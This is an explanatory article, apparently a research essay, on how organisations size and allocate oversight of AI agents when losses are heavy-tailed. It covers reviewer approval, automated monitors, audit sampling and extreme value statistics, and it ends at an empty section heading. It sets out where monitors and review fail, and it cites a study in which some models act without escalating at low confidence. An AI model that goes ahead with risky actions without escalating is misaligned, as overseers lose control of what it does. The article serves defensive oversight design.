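# Sizing oversight of AI agents when harms from their actions are heavy-tailed

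## What an oversight budget is and what heavy-tailed harm means

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other programs or sending messages. It often works through many steps with little human direction between them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines agents similarly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for agents, lists placing orders, moving funds and modifying software as typical things agents do. An action here means one step by which an agent changes something outside itself, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message, so reading a file does not count.

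An oversight budget is the money, reviewer time and computing that an organisation spends in a given period on checking or restricting what its AI agents do. The budget is rarely large enough for a careful review of every action. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action can check about 100,000 in a working year, so a fleet of agents that takes a million actions a year would need ten full-time reviewers.

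The organisation therefore has to decide how large the budget should be, which depends on whether another dollar of oversight would prevent more than a dollar of loss. It also has to decide how to divide the budget among actions so that it prevents the most loss. A company could hire the right number of reviewers and still waste their time by having them all read address changes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats division as the neglected part, and notes that human attention is finite and that every rule about which actions go to a person uses some of it.

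Both decisions become harder when losses are heavy-tailed, which means, roughly, that the largest few can make up most of the total.

### Kinds of oversight and what they cost

The most familiar kind of oversight is approval before an action. The agent proposes a step, the software pauses, and a person accepts or refuses. Turan points out that common frameworks for building agents have this pause built in. Each request still takes the reviewer's time and attention and delays the work. In Turan's simulation, sending every action to the reviewer let more dangerous ones through than sending roughly two-thirds of them. Turan assumed, but did not measure in people, that reviewers become less reliable once requests pass a certain number, and the result follows from that assumption. Anthropic says that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

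An automated check replaces the person with a program, often another language model, that monitors actions as they happen and either halts the agent or passes the case to a human. It can examine every action, which no human reviewer can. However, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents themselves, and that a badly calibrated monitor either sends people too many alerts to handle or misses critical failures. Reviewers and automated checks both have a detection rate, the share of examined harmful actions that they stop.

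In an audit, someone reads the records of a sample of completed actions. This doesn't delay the agent, and the organisation can set the cost by choosing the sample size. An audit can allow the organisation to correct a wrong address or a mistaken discount, but it comes too late to stop an irreversible action, one whose effect the organisation cannot undo by its own means. Partnership on AI counts financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent communications as irreversible, and recommends stronger checks where the stakes are high or the outcome is irreversible. An audit of an irreversible action can still expose a fault before the agent repeats it.

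Unlike all of these, a hard limit does not depend on anyone noticing an error. It is a technical restriction, such as a ceiling on refunds or an account without permission to delete, that caps how much one action or one agent can lose, whatever the agent decides. It costs little to run once in place, but it also prevents the agent from doing some useful work. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) measured this effect in a simulated customer-service agent that handled refunds, coupons and account changes. A fixed cap left the agent with about 75% of its full authority to act. The simulation also counted refusals of legitimate requests as a loss, on the reasoning that refused customers may leave.

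### Frequency, severity and expected loss

Insurers and banks describe harm by its frequency, which is the number of harmful errors in a period, and its severity, which is the size of the loss from one error. Expected loss is the probability-weighted average loss. Over a year, it equals the average number of errors multiplied by the average loss per error.

Two agents can have the same expected loss even though one's mistakes are much harder to notice. An agent that wrongly pays out $50 a hundred times a year has an expected annual loss of $5,000, as does an agent with a one-in-ten chance each year of a single $50,000 mistake. The first agent's owner will see the problem in any month's accounts, while the second's will most likely see no loss for several years and may conclude that there is no problem.

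### Thin tails and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution covers its rare, extreme values. Human height has a thin tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the heights of the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of only 4.8. Adding the tallest man on record to a group of a thousand men would raise their average height by about a millimetre. The average height of a few hundred men therefore closely predicts the average of the next few hundred.

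Data breaches are quite different. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors report breaches to the US health department, and the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* counts 663 in 2024 that each affected 500 people or more. Together they affected about 242.9 million people, and one breach accounted for about 192 million of these, or 79%. Including that breach raises the average size from about 77,000 people to about 366,000. The office also received 74,299 reports of smaller breaches, which together affected 340,618 people. An organisation that allocated its effort by number of breaches would spend about 99% of it on these smaller ones, which accounted for about 0.1% of the people affected.

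A longer record has the same shape as the 2024 figures, which on their own could reflect an unusual year. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) covers 1,713 breaches at US organisations between 2005 and 2017, each of more than 10,000 records. One in ten exceeded a million records. The largest, at 3 billion, made up about a fifth of the 14 billion records in the set. Large breaches can also take a long time to measure. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report*, the final count for the giant 2024 breach, a ransomware attack on the company Change Healthcare, came twenty months after the attack.

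### The tail index

The Pareto distribution is the simplest formula with this behaviour. Let X be the size of a loss and x_m the smallest loss that counts. Then for any x above x_m,

P(X > x) = (x_m/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index. Making a loss ten times larger divides the probability of a loss at least that large by 10^α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. (Newman quotes the exponent of the density curve instead, which is α + 1.) In the breach data, a million records is 100 times the 10,000 minimum, so a one-in-ten probability of a breach at least that large corresponds to α = 0.5, since 100^0.5 is 10.

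The table compares three values of α for a pure Pareto distribution.

| Tail index α | A tenfold larger loss is rarer by a factor of | Mean loss | Typical share of the largest in 1,000 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.5 times the minimum | under 1% |
| 1.2 | 16 | 6 times the minimum | about 10% |
| 0.8 | 6 | infinite | about 30% |

At α = 3 the mean is a good guide because most losses lie near it and no single loss adds much to the total. At α = 1.2 the mean still exists, but only about 12% of losses are larger than it, so the average of a short record will usually be below the true mean. The largest loss's share of the total shrinks slowly as the number of losses grows. Among a million losses at α = 1.2, it is still typically between 2% and 3%.

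At α = 0.8 the mean is infinite. As Newman explains, any real set of losses still has a finite average, because it is a finite list of finite numbers, but that average varies enormously from one set to the next, and a longer record does not make it stable. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) collects earlier results showing that the largest loss's share of the total shrinks to zero only if the mean is finite, and that for α below 1 the total tends, on average, to 1/(1−α) times the largest loss. At α = 0.8 that is five times, whether the record holds ten thousand losses or ten billion.

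Values this low appear in real data. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites published estimates of 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses and 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber risk. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied insurance claims from cyber events that hit several organisations at once and found that events became five to seven times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. That corresponds to α between about 0.7 and 0.85, although they measured size by the number of victims, as a stand-in for financial loss.

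The tail of a harm distribution can be extremely heavy when harm is measured in records and much less heavy when it is measured in dollars. For hacking breaches since 2014, Wheatley and colleagues estimate a tail index α of about 0.35 in records. They also cite two studies in which the cost of a breach rises more slowly than its size, as the size to the power 0.76 in one and 0.3 in the other. Dividing 0.35 by those powers gives a tail index for the money lost of about 0.5 or about 1.2. The study that found the power 0.3 included larger breaches, so it is probably more informative about the tail.

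There is also a fair objection to using infinite means. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from such a model, and that modellers can always cut the distribution off at some maximum. A breach, for example, cannot expose more records than exist. A cut-off makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the maximum the modeller chooses. With α = 0.8 and a minimum loss of $10,000, raising the maximum from $10 million to $1 billion triples the mean, from about $120,000 to about $360,000. An organisation that doesn't know its real maximum therefore still can't reliably estimate its mean loss.

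### The running example

In this example, an organisation's agents take 1,000,000 actions a year. Class A actions are routine and have small, fixed losses. Class B actions are irreversible and make up 1% of the total, close to the 0.8% that Anthropic estimated for its own traffic.

| | Class A: routine | Class B: irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per year | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
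| Expected errors per year | 9,900 | 10 |
| Loss per error | $50 | Pareto, minimum $10,000, α = 1.2 |
| Mean loss per error | $50 | $60,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $495,000 | $600,000 |

The mean for class B comes from the Pareto formula for α above 1, α·x_m/(α−1), which here is 1.2 × $10,000 / 0.2. Half of all class B errors cost less than about $18,000. About one in 250 costs more than $1 million, so with ten errors a year, a loss that large happens about once every 25 years.

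The weak point of the example is its tail index of 1.2, because no one has yet measured the index for losses from agents' actions. Trout and colleagues write only that the distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling the largest losses, and they judge the public incident data too noisy and too short to support strong conclusions. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), which proposes an automated check for multi-step tasks, treats the practical distribution of risk as unknown and approximates it by sampling. The heavy tail is therefore an assumption borrowed from banking and cyber losses, and it still has to be tested against evidence. It is plausible because agents move money and handle data through the same systems that produced those losses. Trout and colleagues also report that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, so one defect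 could do damage in many places at once. However, most agents may have too little authority to cause very large losses, in which case the tail would end at a fairly small loss.

These results depend heavily on α. If α were 3 and the rest of the example stayed the same, the mean class B loss would fall to $15,000, and class B would cost $150,000 a year, less than a third of what class A costs. A loss above $1 million would occur about once in 100,000 years. If α were 0.8, a loss that large would occur about once every four years, and the expected class B loss would be infinite.

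## Why average cost per error sends review to the wrong actions

### The break-even rule

Reviewing an action before the agent takes it pays for itself when

cost of review < error rate × loss per error × detection rate

The right-hand side is the average loss that one review prevents. In the running example, a class A action has a 1% chance of being an error that costs $50. A reviewer who caught every error would prevent an average loss of $0.50 per action, and one who catches half of them prevents $0.25. The calculations below assume that a review costs $2 and that reviewers catch half of the errors they examine.

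*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a simpler version of the rule for an agent that must either act or hand the decision to a person. The agent should hand it over whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the threshold is 75%. The proof assumes that every error costs the same and that the person never makes a mistake. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) allows for reviewers who make mistakes. Review then makes sense only if its cost plus the expected loss from the remaining errors is less than the expected loss without review.

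An organisation can't safely leave this calculation to the agent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions such as loan approvals, told them how accurate their predictions were likely to be, and recorded when they asked for help. One model usually acted without asking once its accuracy passed about 53%, while others still usually asked at over 90%. Training one model on examples that worked through the costs almost eliminated its mistakes when errors cost 2 to 50 times as much as asking. Newer models have since overtaken these eight, but irreversible actions are a much harder case. An average class B error costs 30,000 times as much as a $2 review, so an agent should skip review only if it is more than 99.997% likely to be right. Class B actions are right 99.9% of the time, so this rule sends all of them to a reviewer, but an agent would have to know its own reliability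 extremely precisely to work that out.

### An optimal level of oversight

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, apply similar reasoning to a whole system. They write the expected loss per decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by producing a wrong output. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 (a person decides everything) to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. If a wrong output does harm exactly when the system executes it, P(H | F, A) is the probability that nothing stops it, which an organisation can measure from how often its controls work.

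They then add the costs of automation and oversight to the expected loss and look for the cheapest level of automation. At that level, a little more automation would add as much expected loss as it saved in other costs:

C′auto(A) + C′oversight(A) + P(F) × E[S | H] × dP(H | F, A)/dA = 0

The optimal amount of automation falls as the average severity of failures rises. In one example, a lender's software decides 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 on average. With little oversight, 85% of failures cause harm, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. If people review every approval above $10,000, only 15% of failures cause harm, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. The review costs $100,000 a month, so it saves a net $950,000.

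This derivation uses one finite average for severity at every level of automation and ignores the shape of the distribution. For instance, the lender's staff review only the larger approvals, but the calculation assigns $50,000 to every harmful failure, so it can't help decide whether $10,000 is the right threshold. Srivastava and Sah leave open how severity varies with automation, and they note that an agent's failures may compound over several actions before anyone detects them. If failures do compound, earlier detection makes losses smaller as well as rarer, and the formula understates the value of oversight.

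Their other example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They use $500 million, an estimate of the firm's maximum exposure, as the average severity, and infer from the actual loss that each update had a 98% chance of failure. That inference is weak because a single loss could also have come from a very unlikely failure.

### One average for two kinds of error

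In the running example, a perfect review is worth $0.50 for a class A action and $60 for a class B action, or 120 times as much, when each class's error rate is multiplied by its own mean loss per error. An analyst who has only the overall average would favor class A instead. Total expected loss is $1,095,000 a year over 9,910 errors, or about $110 per error. Multiplying that average by each class's error rate values a perfect review at $1.10 for class A and $0.11 for class B, because class A's error rate is ten times higher.

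| | Class A: routine | Class B: irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a perfect review, pooled average | $1.10 | $0.11 |
| Value of a perfect review, class's own mean | $0.50 | $60 |
| Cost of reviewing the whole class at $2 each | $1,980,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss prevented at 50% detection | $247,500 | $300,000 |

Each dollar spent on reviewing class B prevents $15 of loss, compared with about 12 cents for class A. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the detection rate. Class B reviews would break even if reviewers caught only one error in 30, whereas class A reviews would lose money even if reviewers caught everything.

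The pooled average's effect on the budget depends on the price of a review. At $2, neither class appears worth reviewing, so the organisation reviews nothing and gives up a net saving of $280,000 a year. If an automated check with the same detection rate costs $0.50 per action, the pooled average justifies checking all of class A and none of class B, so the organisation spends $495,000 to prevent $247,500 of loss. If management instead hires one reviewer, who can check 100,000 actions a year, following the pooled ranking puts that person entirely on class A and prevents $25,000 of loss. Starting with class B and spending the remaining time on class A would prevent $322,500.

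*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a formula that invites this mistake because it uses one figure for the expected harm from an unreviewed action. When errors do not spread from one action to the next, the best policy under the formula is to review everything if that figure exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. The fleet's average harm is about $1.10 per action, so at $2 a review the organisation would review nothing. When errors do spread, the best policy can be to review only a fraction of actions, such as about a fifth for one low-stakes agent, but the formula doesn't identify which ones. It gives sensible answers when applied to each class separately.

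Lonkar proves a related result for any quality score that averages several measures. One system can score higher than another and still be worse on the measure that matters most. Lonkar proposes setting a separate limit for each kind of critical error, so that good performance elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it.

Reviewers also refuse some correct actions, and Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026) subtracts the cost of those refusals from the value of review. Kovrr sells estimates of AI risk, but the subtraction is right. If reviewers wrongly refused 1% of class B actions, or about 100 a year, each refusal would have to cost $2,800 to cancel the net saving. Class A reviews already lose money, so the cost of wrong refusals would add to the loss.

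### Short records

Once the organisation separates the classes, it needs to estimate the mean class B loss from about ten losses a year. For Pareto losses, the largest of n losses is typically about x_m × n^(1/α), the size that one loss in n exceeds. With a minimum of $10,000 and α = 1.2, that is about $68,000 for ten losses and about $3.2 million for 1,000 losses, which would take a century to collect.

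Much of the true mean comes from losses larger than these. Losses above $68,000 contribute about two-thirds of the $60,000 mean, and losses above $3.2 million still contribute almost a third. A record without any losses that large will therefore give an average that is too low. The median average is about $31,000 for records of ten losses, roughly half the true mean, and about $46,000 for records of 1,000 losses. About five records in six give an average below the true mean.

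Statistics textbooks and *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution* (2012) call the sample mean unbiased, which means that its errors cancel across many records. Most records still give too low a figure, while a few contain an enormous loss and give a figure that is far too high. *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* (2009) likewise finds that sample means are typically well below the population mean when the tail index is below 1, but reports no systematic shift above 1. An organisation has only one record, and if one of its ten losses happened to be $3.2 million, its estimate would be more than five times the true mean. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) also describes how sensitive the sample mean is to a single outlier, and shows that adjusting it by a fixed safety margin does not solve the problem.

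More data reduces the shortfall very slowly. At α = 1.2, the typical shortfall is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the number of losses, so halving it takes 64 times as many losses. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes the law of large numbers as working "extremely slowly" for a tail index between 1 and 2. It treats even 100 million observations as a small sample for estimating the tail's share of the total when α = 1.1.

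The error rate is uncertain too. Lonkar calculates that an auditor who wants 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1% must check about 3,000 independent cases and find no errors. That is almost a third of a year's class B actions. If an auditor checks 300 and finds no errors, the rate could still be close to 1%, ten times the true rate in the example.

### Counting the errors that reviewers catch

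Many organisations would judge reviewers by how many errors they catch, which makes class B review look like a waste of time and pushes effort further towards class A. A reviewer who checks 60 actions an hour catches a class A error about every three hours, but a class B error only about every 33 hours. An hour of review costs $120 in either class, but it prevents an average of $15 of loss in class A and $1,800 in class B.

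The class B reviewer will probably also appear to have saved little money, because half of class B errors would have cost less than about $18,000. If the manager then moves the reviewer to class A, the organisation will find and record fewer class B errors, so its estimates for class B will rest on even less evidence.

Tax audits offer a real-world parallel. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) compared models for choosing which US taxpayers to audit. Some predicted whether a return was misreported, and others predicted by how much. Predicting the amount moved audits from lower-income to higher-income taxpayers and raised the total under-reported tax that the audits would detect.

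### What expected value can and cannot do

A defender of expected-value arithmetic could fairly reply that the break-even rule ranks the classes correctly, however heavy the tail, if it uses the correct finite mean for each class. In the example, even a poor estimate of the mean gives the right ranking. At $2 a review and 50% detection, class B is worth reviewing if its mean loss is above $4,000. The smallest class B loss is $10,000, so a single recorded loss would be enough to justify the reviews.

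The short record does matter when a review's cost is closer to the loss it prevents. Suppose the organisation considers a ten-minute review of each class B action at $20, with the same detection rate. The review would prevent $30 of loss per action and save a net $100,000 a year. But with the typical estimate from ten losses, $31,000, it appears to prevent only $15.50 per action, so the organisation rejects it.

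Separating actions into more classes reduces the pooling error but leaves less data on each class. If the organisation divided class B into 50 equal types of action, each would have 200 actions a year and an average of 0.2 errors. About four in five types would have no errors in a given year, and an analyst who took those records at face value would spend nothing on reviewing those types. The organisation therefore needs outside information about how large the losses could be, from other firms' losses or from a model of the tail.

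The defence fails completely if the mean is infinite. At α = 0.8, class B would have an infinite expected loss, and so would another irreversible class with a tenth as many errors. Expected value can't rank one above the other, although the organisation would want to review the more error-prone class first.

Expected value also fails when a loss could destroy the organisation. An extra 12,000 routine errors at $50 each would cost $600,000 a year, the same as class B, so expected value treats the two as equally bad. But the routine errors would arrive steadily and the company could plan for them, whereas a company with $1 million in reserves would face a class B loss larger than its reserves about once every 25 years. Knight Capital's loss nearly exhausted its capital, and another firm later acquired it, so it could not average that loss over many good years.

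### Two sampling methods for audits

Audits of completed actions can improve the estimates that the break-even rule needs, but only if auditors choose the sample carefully. A random sample of 1,000 actions from the fleet would contain about ten class B actions and, 99% of the time, no class B errors. According to a rule of thumb that Thomson Reuters reports from the American accountants' sampling guide, an auditor who doesn't divide the items into groups typically needs a sample 10% to 50% larger, and at least twice as large if the items vary extremely.

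Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, determines how many items to take from each group. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the general form:

n_h ∝ N_h × S_h / √c_h

Here n_h is the number of items to sample from group h, N_h is the group's size, S_h is the standard deviation of the loss per item, and c_h is the cost of checking one item. This allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall average for a given budget. It favours groups whose losses vary widely, since a few items are enough to describe a uniform group.

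In the running example, the standard deviation of the loss per action is about $5 for class A. For class B it is infinite, as it is for any Pareto distribution with α of 2 or less, so the formula needs an assumed maximum loss. With a maximum of $10 million, the standard deviation is about $7,900 and class B receives 94% of the audits, despite making up 1% of the actions. The exact maximum matters little here, since class B would still receive 86% of the audits with a maximum of $1 million and 98% with $100 million.

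The greater difficulty is that nobody knows the standard deviations in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies audits of AI outputs, notes that they depend on which outputs are correct, which is what the audit is meant to find out. Estimating them from a small pilot sample can make matters worse. If a group has no errors in the pilot, its estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets little or no further attention. Morikawa and colleagues simulated five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%. The worst method that relied on pilot estimates produced squared errors up to 79 times those of an allocation with known standard deviations. Their method allows for uncertainty about each group's standard deviation, so it keeps sampling groups with little data, and it stayed within about 15% of the ideal.

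That result may not apply to irreversible actions. The method's guarantees require finite variance, and Morikawa and colleagues list heavy tails among its limitations. Even the rarest errors they studied were 20 times as common as class B errors. A pilot of 30 class B actions would find no errors 97% of the time. For such actions, it is safer to base the allocation on an assumed maximum loss than on a pilot.

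The benefit of unequal allocation also depends on how much the groups differ. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, add a weight for each task's importance and learn the variances as human checks come in. On a 68-question survey, their method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with at most 4.5% fewer human answers. In constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty all varied together, it reduced the error by up to 40%. The standard deviations in the running example differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so the gain there should be much larger.

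Neyman allocation still treats all actions within a group alike. Monetary-unit sampling, a standard method in financial auditing, instead gives each item a chance of selection proportional to its value. The auditor divides the total value by the sample size to get an interval. If 10,000 payments total $50 million and the sample size is 100, the interval is $500,000, and a $5,000 payment has about a 1% chance of selection. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which sets sampling methods for audits of several EU funds, requires auditors using this method to check every item above the interval, with narrow exceptions. They then sample from the rest. Auditors add the errors they find in the large items directly to the total, so the items that could distort an estimate most add no sampling uncertainty.

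*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops a version of weighted sampling in which an AI system's predictions about each transaction can also influence which ones are sampled, while keeping a statistical guarantee on the estimated share of money that is misstated.

The method works for payments because the amount gives a rough upper limit on the loss. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes the general principle as sampling in proportion to a bound on the error, which in a financial audit is the reported value of the account. A deleted database or a message to the wrong recipient has no reported value, so the organisation has to estimate the largest loss it could cause. If that estimate is far too low, the action will rarely enter the sample. The EU rules let auditors use their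 judgement to add other items to the group they check in full. An organisation could avoid the problem in the same way by checking every bulk deletion or change of access rights, whatever amount its records show.

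## How extreme value methods estimate losses larger than any yet seen

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of very large events, including ones larger than any on record. Engineers use it to design ocean structures that can survive a 1-in-500-year storm, and insurers use it to plan for catastrophic claims. An organisation with about ten class B losses a year has a similar problem, because its records probably don't yet include a loss of the size that could ruin it.

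Most recorded losses are of ordinary size, so they largely determine the shape of a curve fitted to all the losses. Such a curve can match the record well overall and still be badly wrong about the tail (Hardy and Saunders, 2022, *Chapter 5 of Quantitative Enterprise Risk Management*). Extreme value methods fit a curve to only the largest losses and extend it to estimate even larger ones.

### Peaks over threshold

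The usual method in risk management is peaks over threshold. The analyst picks a high threshold u, sets aside every loss below it, and calculates how far each remaining loss exceeds it. The analyst then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses:

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The left-hand side is the probability that a loss X exceeds the threshold by more than y, given that it exceeds the threshold. The scale β sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. For a heavy tail, ξ = 1/α, so the running example's α of 1.2 corresponds to a ξ of about 0.83. The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. A ξ of zero gives a thin, exponential tail, and a negative ξ means losses have a maximum.

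The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies using this one formula for many kinds of loss. As the threshold rises, the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution more and more closely, for almost any overall distribution of losses. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, noted that the required condition holds for all common continuous distributions. Analysts can therefore estimate large losses without modeling ordinary ones. However, the theorem describes a limit and gives no rule for how high the threshold must be.

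Analysts usually find ξ and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded excesses most probable. If N_u of the n recorded losses exceed the threshold, the estimated probability of a loss above some larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (N_u/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Value at risk at level q is the loss that only a fraction 1 − q of losses exceed. Setting the probability above to 1 − q and solving for x gives

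VaR_q = u + (β/ξ) × [((N_u/n)/(1 − q))^ξ − 1]

Expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond the value at risk, is

ES_q = (VaR_q + β − ξu)/(1 − ξ)

This formula holds only if ξ is below 1. Otherwise, expected shortfall is infinite.

Hardy and Saunders work through an example with 200 motor insurance claims, of which 24 exceeded a threshold of $1 million and the largest was $11.3 million. With ξ = 0.80 and β = $0.65 million, the formulas give a 99.9% value at risk of $37.6 million, more than three times the largest claim, and an expected shortfall of $187 million. Expected shortfall is so much larger because its formula divides by 1 − ξ, which multiplies the result by five here and would multiply it by ten if ξ were 0.9.

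### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too low includes ordinary losses that don't follow the tail's pattern, which biases the estimate. If the threshold is too high, so few losses remain that each has a large effect on the estimate.

To help choose the threshold, analysts usually plot the average excess above each possible one. For a generalized Pareto distribution with a finite mean, this plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so they look for the lowest threshold above which it is roughly straight. In the running example the slope is 5, so class B errors costing more than $1 million exceed that amount by $5 million on average. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, mention a cruder rule that they find works well, using only the largest 5% of losses.

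The choice of threshold matters less when there are many large losses. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*, analysed 2,167 Danish fire losses of more than 1 million kroner each. The 109 losses above a threshold of 10 million kroner gave a ξ of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.14. They estimated the 99% value at risk at 27 million kroner, with a confidence range of 23 to 33 million, and expected shortfall at 58 million, with a much wider range of 42 to 155 million. They suggest that results are often robust to the choice of threshold.

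Hardy and Saunders got very different results for US hurricane losses from 1940 to 2012, where a small change in the threshold greatly changed the estimates. Only 19 of the 179 storms caused more than $20 billion of damage. With the threshold at $20 billion, they estimated ξ at 0.75 and the 99% expected shortfall at $230 billion, about two and a half times the loss from the worst storm in the record. Raising the threshold to $21 billion increased ξ to 1.2, which makes expected shortfall infinite. The first estimate of ξ had a standard error of 0.41, so a change of that size is unsurprising. For many years, an organisation's record of losses from its agents will be more like the hurricane data than the Danish fire data.

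### The Hill estimator

The statistician Bruce Hill proposed a simpler way to estimate the tail index in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution* (1975). It assumes that losses follow a power law above the threshold and assumes nothing about smaller ones:

1/α = (1/k) × [ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(X_k/u)]

Here X₁ to X_k are the k losses above the threshold u, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula takes the ratio of each loss to the threshold and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Heavier tails produce larger ratios and therefore a smaller α.

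The standard error of the estimate is about α/√k. With 50 tail losses and an estimate of 1.2, the standard error is 0.17, so the 95% range runs from 0.87 to 1.53. This includes values of 1 or below, for which the mean loss is infinite. The organisation would need five years to collect 50 tail losses if every class B loss belongs to the tail, as the running example assumes, and 50 years if only the largest tenth do. It would need about 140 tail losses to rule out an infinite mean with 95% confidence.

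Even this range is optimistic, because the Hill estimator gains precision by assuming an exact power law. A generalized Pareto fit also estimates the scale, and with the same 50 losses its 95% range for α would run from about 0.75 to 3. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000) describe practical difficulties with the Hill estimator in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, and show that the standard plot of the estimate against k is less informative than an alternative unless the data come from a Pareto distribution. On the hurricane data, Hardy and Saunders got quite different estimates from the Hill and generalized Pareto methods, and judged that the record had too few large losses for the Hill estimator.

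### Why one loss dominates a bad year

The formulas above describe the loss from a single error, but an organisation that plans by the year also needs to know how large its total losses in a year could be. Heavy tails make this easier to calculate, because when the total is very large, one loss usually accounts for most of it.

If two class B errors together cost more than $2 million, one of them probably accounts for most of the loss. The chance that at least one costs more than $2 million alone is about 0.35%, over 200 times the chance that both cost more than $1 million, which is about 0.0016%. Heights, by contrast, are thin-tailed, so two men whose heights add up to 4 metres are probably both about 2 metres tall.

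Böcker and Klüppelberg used this property to derive the single-loss approximation in *Operational VaR* (2005). For a large enough amount x, the sum of n independent losses exceeds x about as often as the largest of them does:

P(X₁ + … + X_n > x) ≈ P(largest loss > x) ≈ n × P(X > x)

The last step works because two losses above x in the same year are very unlikely. The number of losses also varies from year to year. If its average is λ, then the year's total S satisfies

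P(S > x) ≈ λ × P(X > x)

For Pareto losses, P(X > x) = (x_m/x)^α. Setting the right-hand side to 1 − q and solving for x gives the value at risk for the whole year:

VaR_q ≈ x_m × (λ/(1 − q))^(1/α)

For class B, λ is 10 and x_m is $10,000. At q = 99.9%, the level the Basel II banking rules set for operational risk, λ/(1 − q) is 10,000. With α = 1.2, the result is about $21.5 million, a total the organisation would exceed about once in 1,000 years. The table shows how strongly this figure depends on α.

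| Tail index α | Expected loss per year | 1-in-1,000-year loss | Average loss in the years that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $300,000 | $4.6 million | $14 million |
| 1.2 | $600,000 | $21.5 million | $129 million |
| 1.0 | infinite | $100 million | infinite |
| 0.8 | infinite | $1 billion | infinite |

With 50 tail losses, the Hill estimate of the tail index ranges from 0.87 to 1.53. The 1-in-1,000-year loss would be about $400 million at the low end of that range and about $4 million at the high end, so five years of class B records would leave the organisation uncertain about the size of that loss by a factor of about 100.

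Böcker and Klüppelberg also express the value at risk as a multiple of the most likely size of the year's largest loss, which an experienced manager might be able to guess. For class B that size is about $41,000, and the 1-in-1,000-year loss is 524 times as large. The multiple rises to 2,000 at α = 1 and to about 15,500 at α = 0.8. A manager's experience of ordinary years is therefore little use without a good estimate of α.

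By the same formula, if the organisation ran ten times as many class B actions with the same error rate, its expected loss would be ten times as large, but its 1-in-1,000-year loss would be only 6.8 times as large. At α = 0.8, the 1-in-1,000-year loss would be about 18 times as large, so it would grow faster than the number of actions.

The approximation is good for very rare losses but poor for common ones. Böcker and Klüppelberg compared it with simulations and found a closer match at α = 1.1 than at 1.5. Böcker and Sprittulla (2006), in *Operational VaR Meaningful Means*, refined it for losses with a finite mean, significantly reducing its error. In the running example, adding the average cost of the year's other errors, $600,000, raises the $21.5 million by about 3%. Peters, Targino and Shevchenko (2013), in *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations*, warn that such formulas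 are exact only in the limit of extremely large losses. For a 1-in-10-year loss, the formula gives about $464,000 but omits the year's other errors, which would typically add around $300,000.

### Whether the methods add risk of their own

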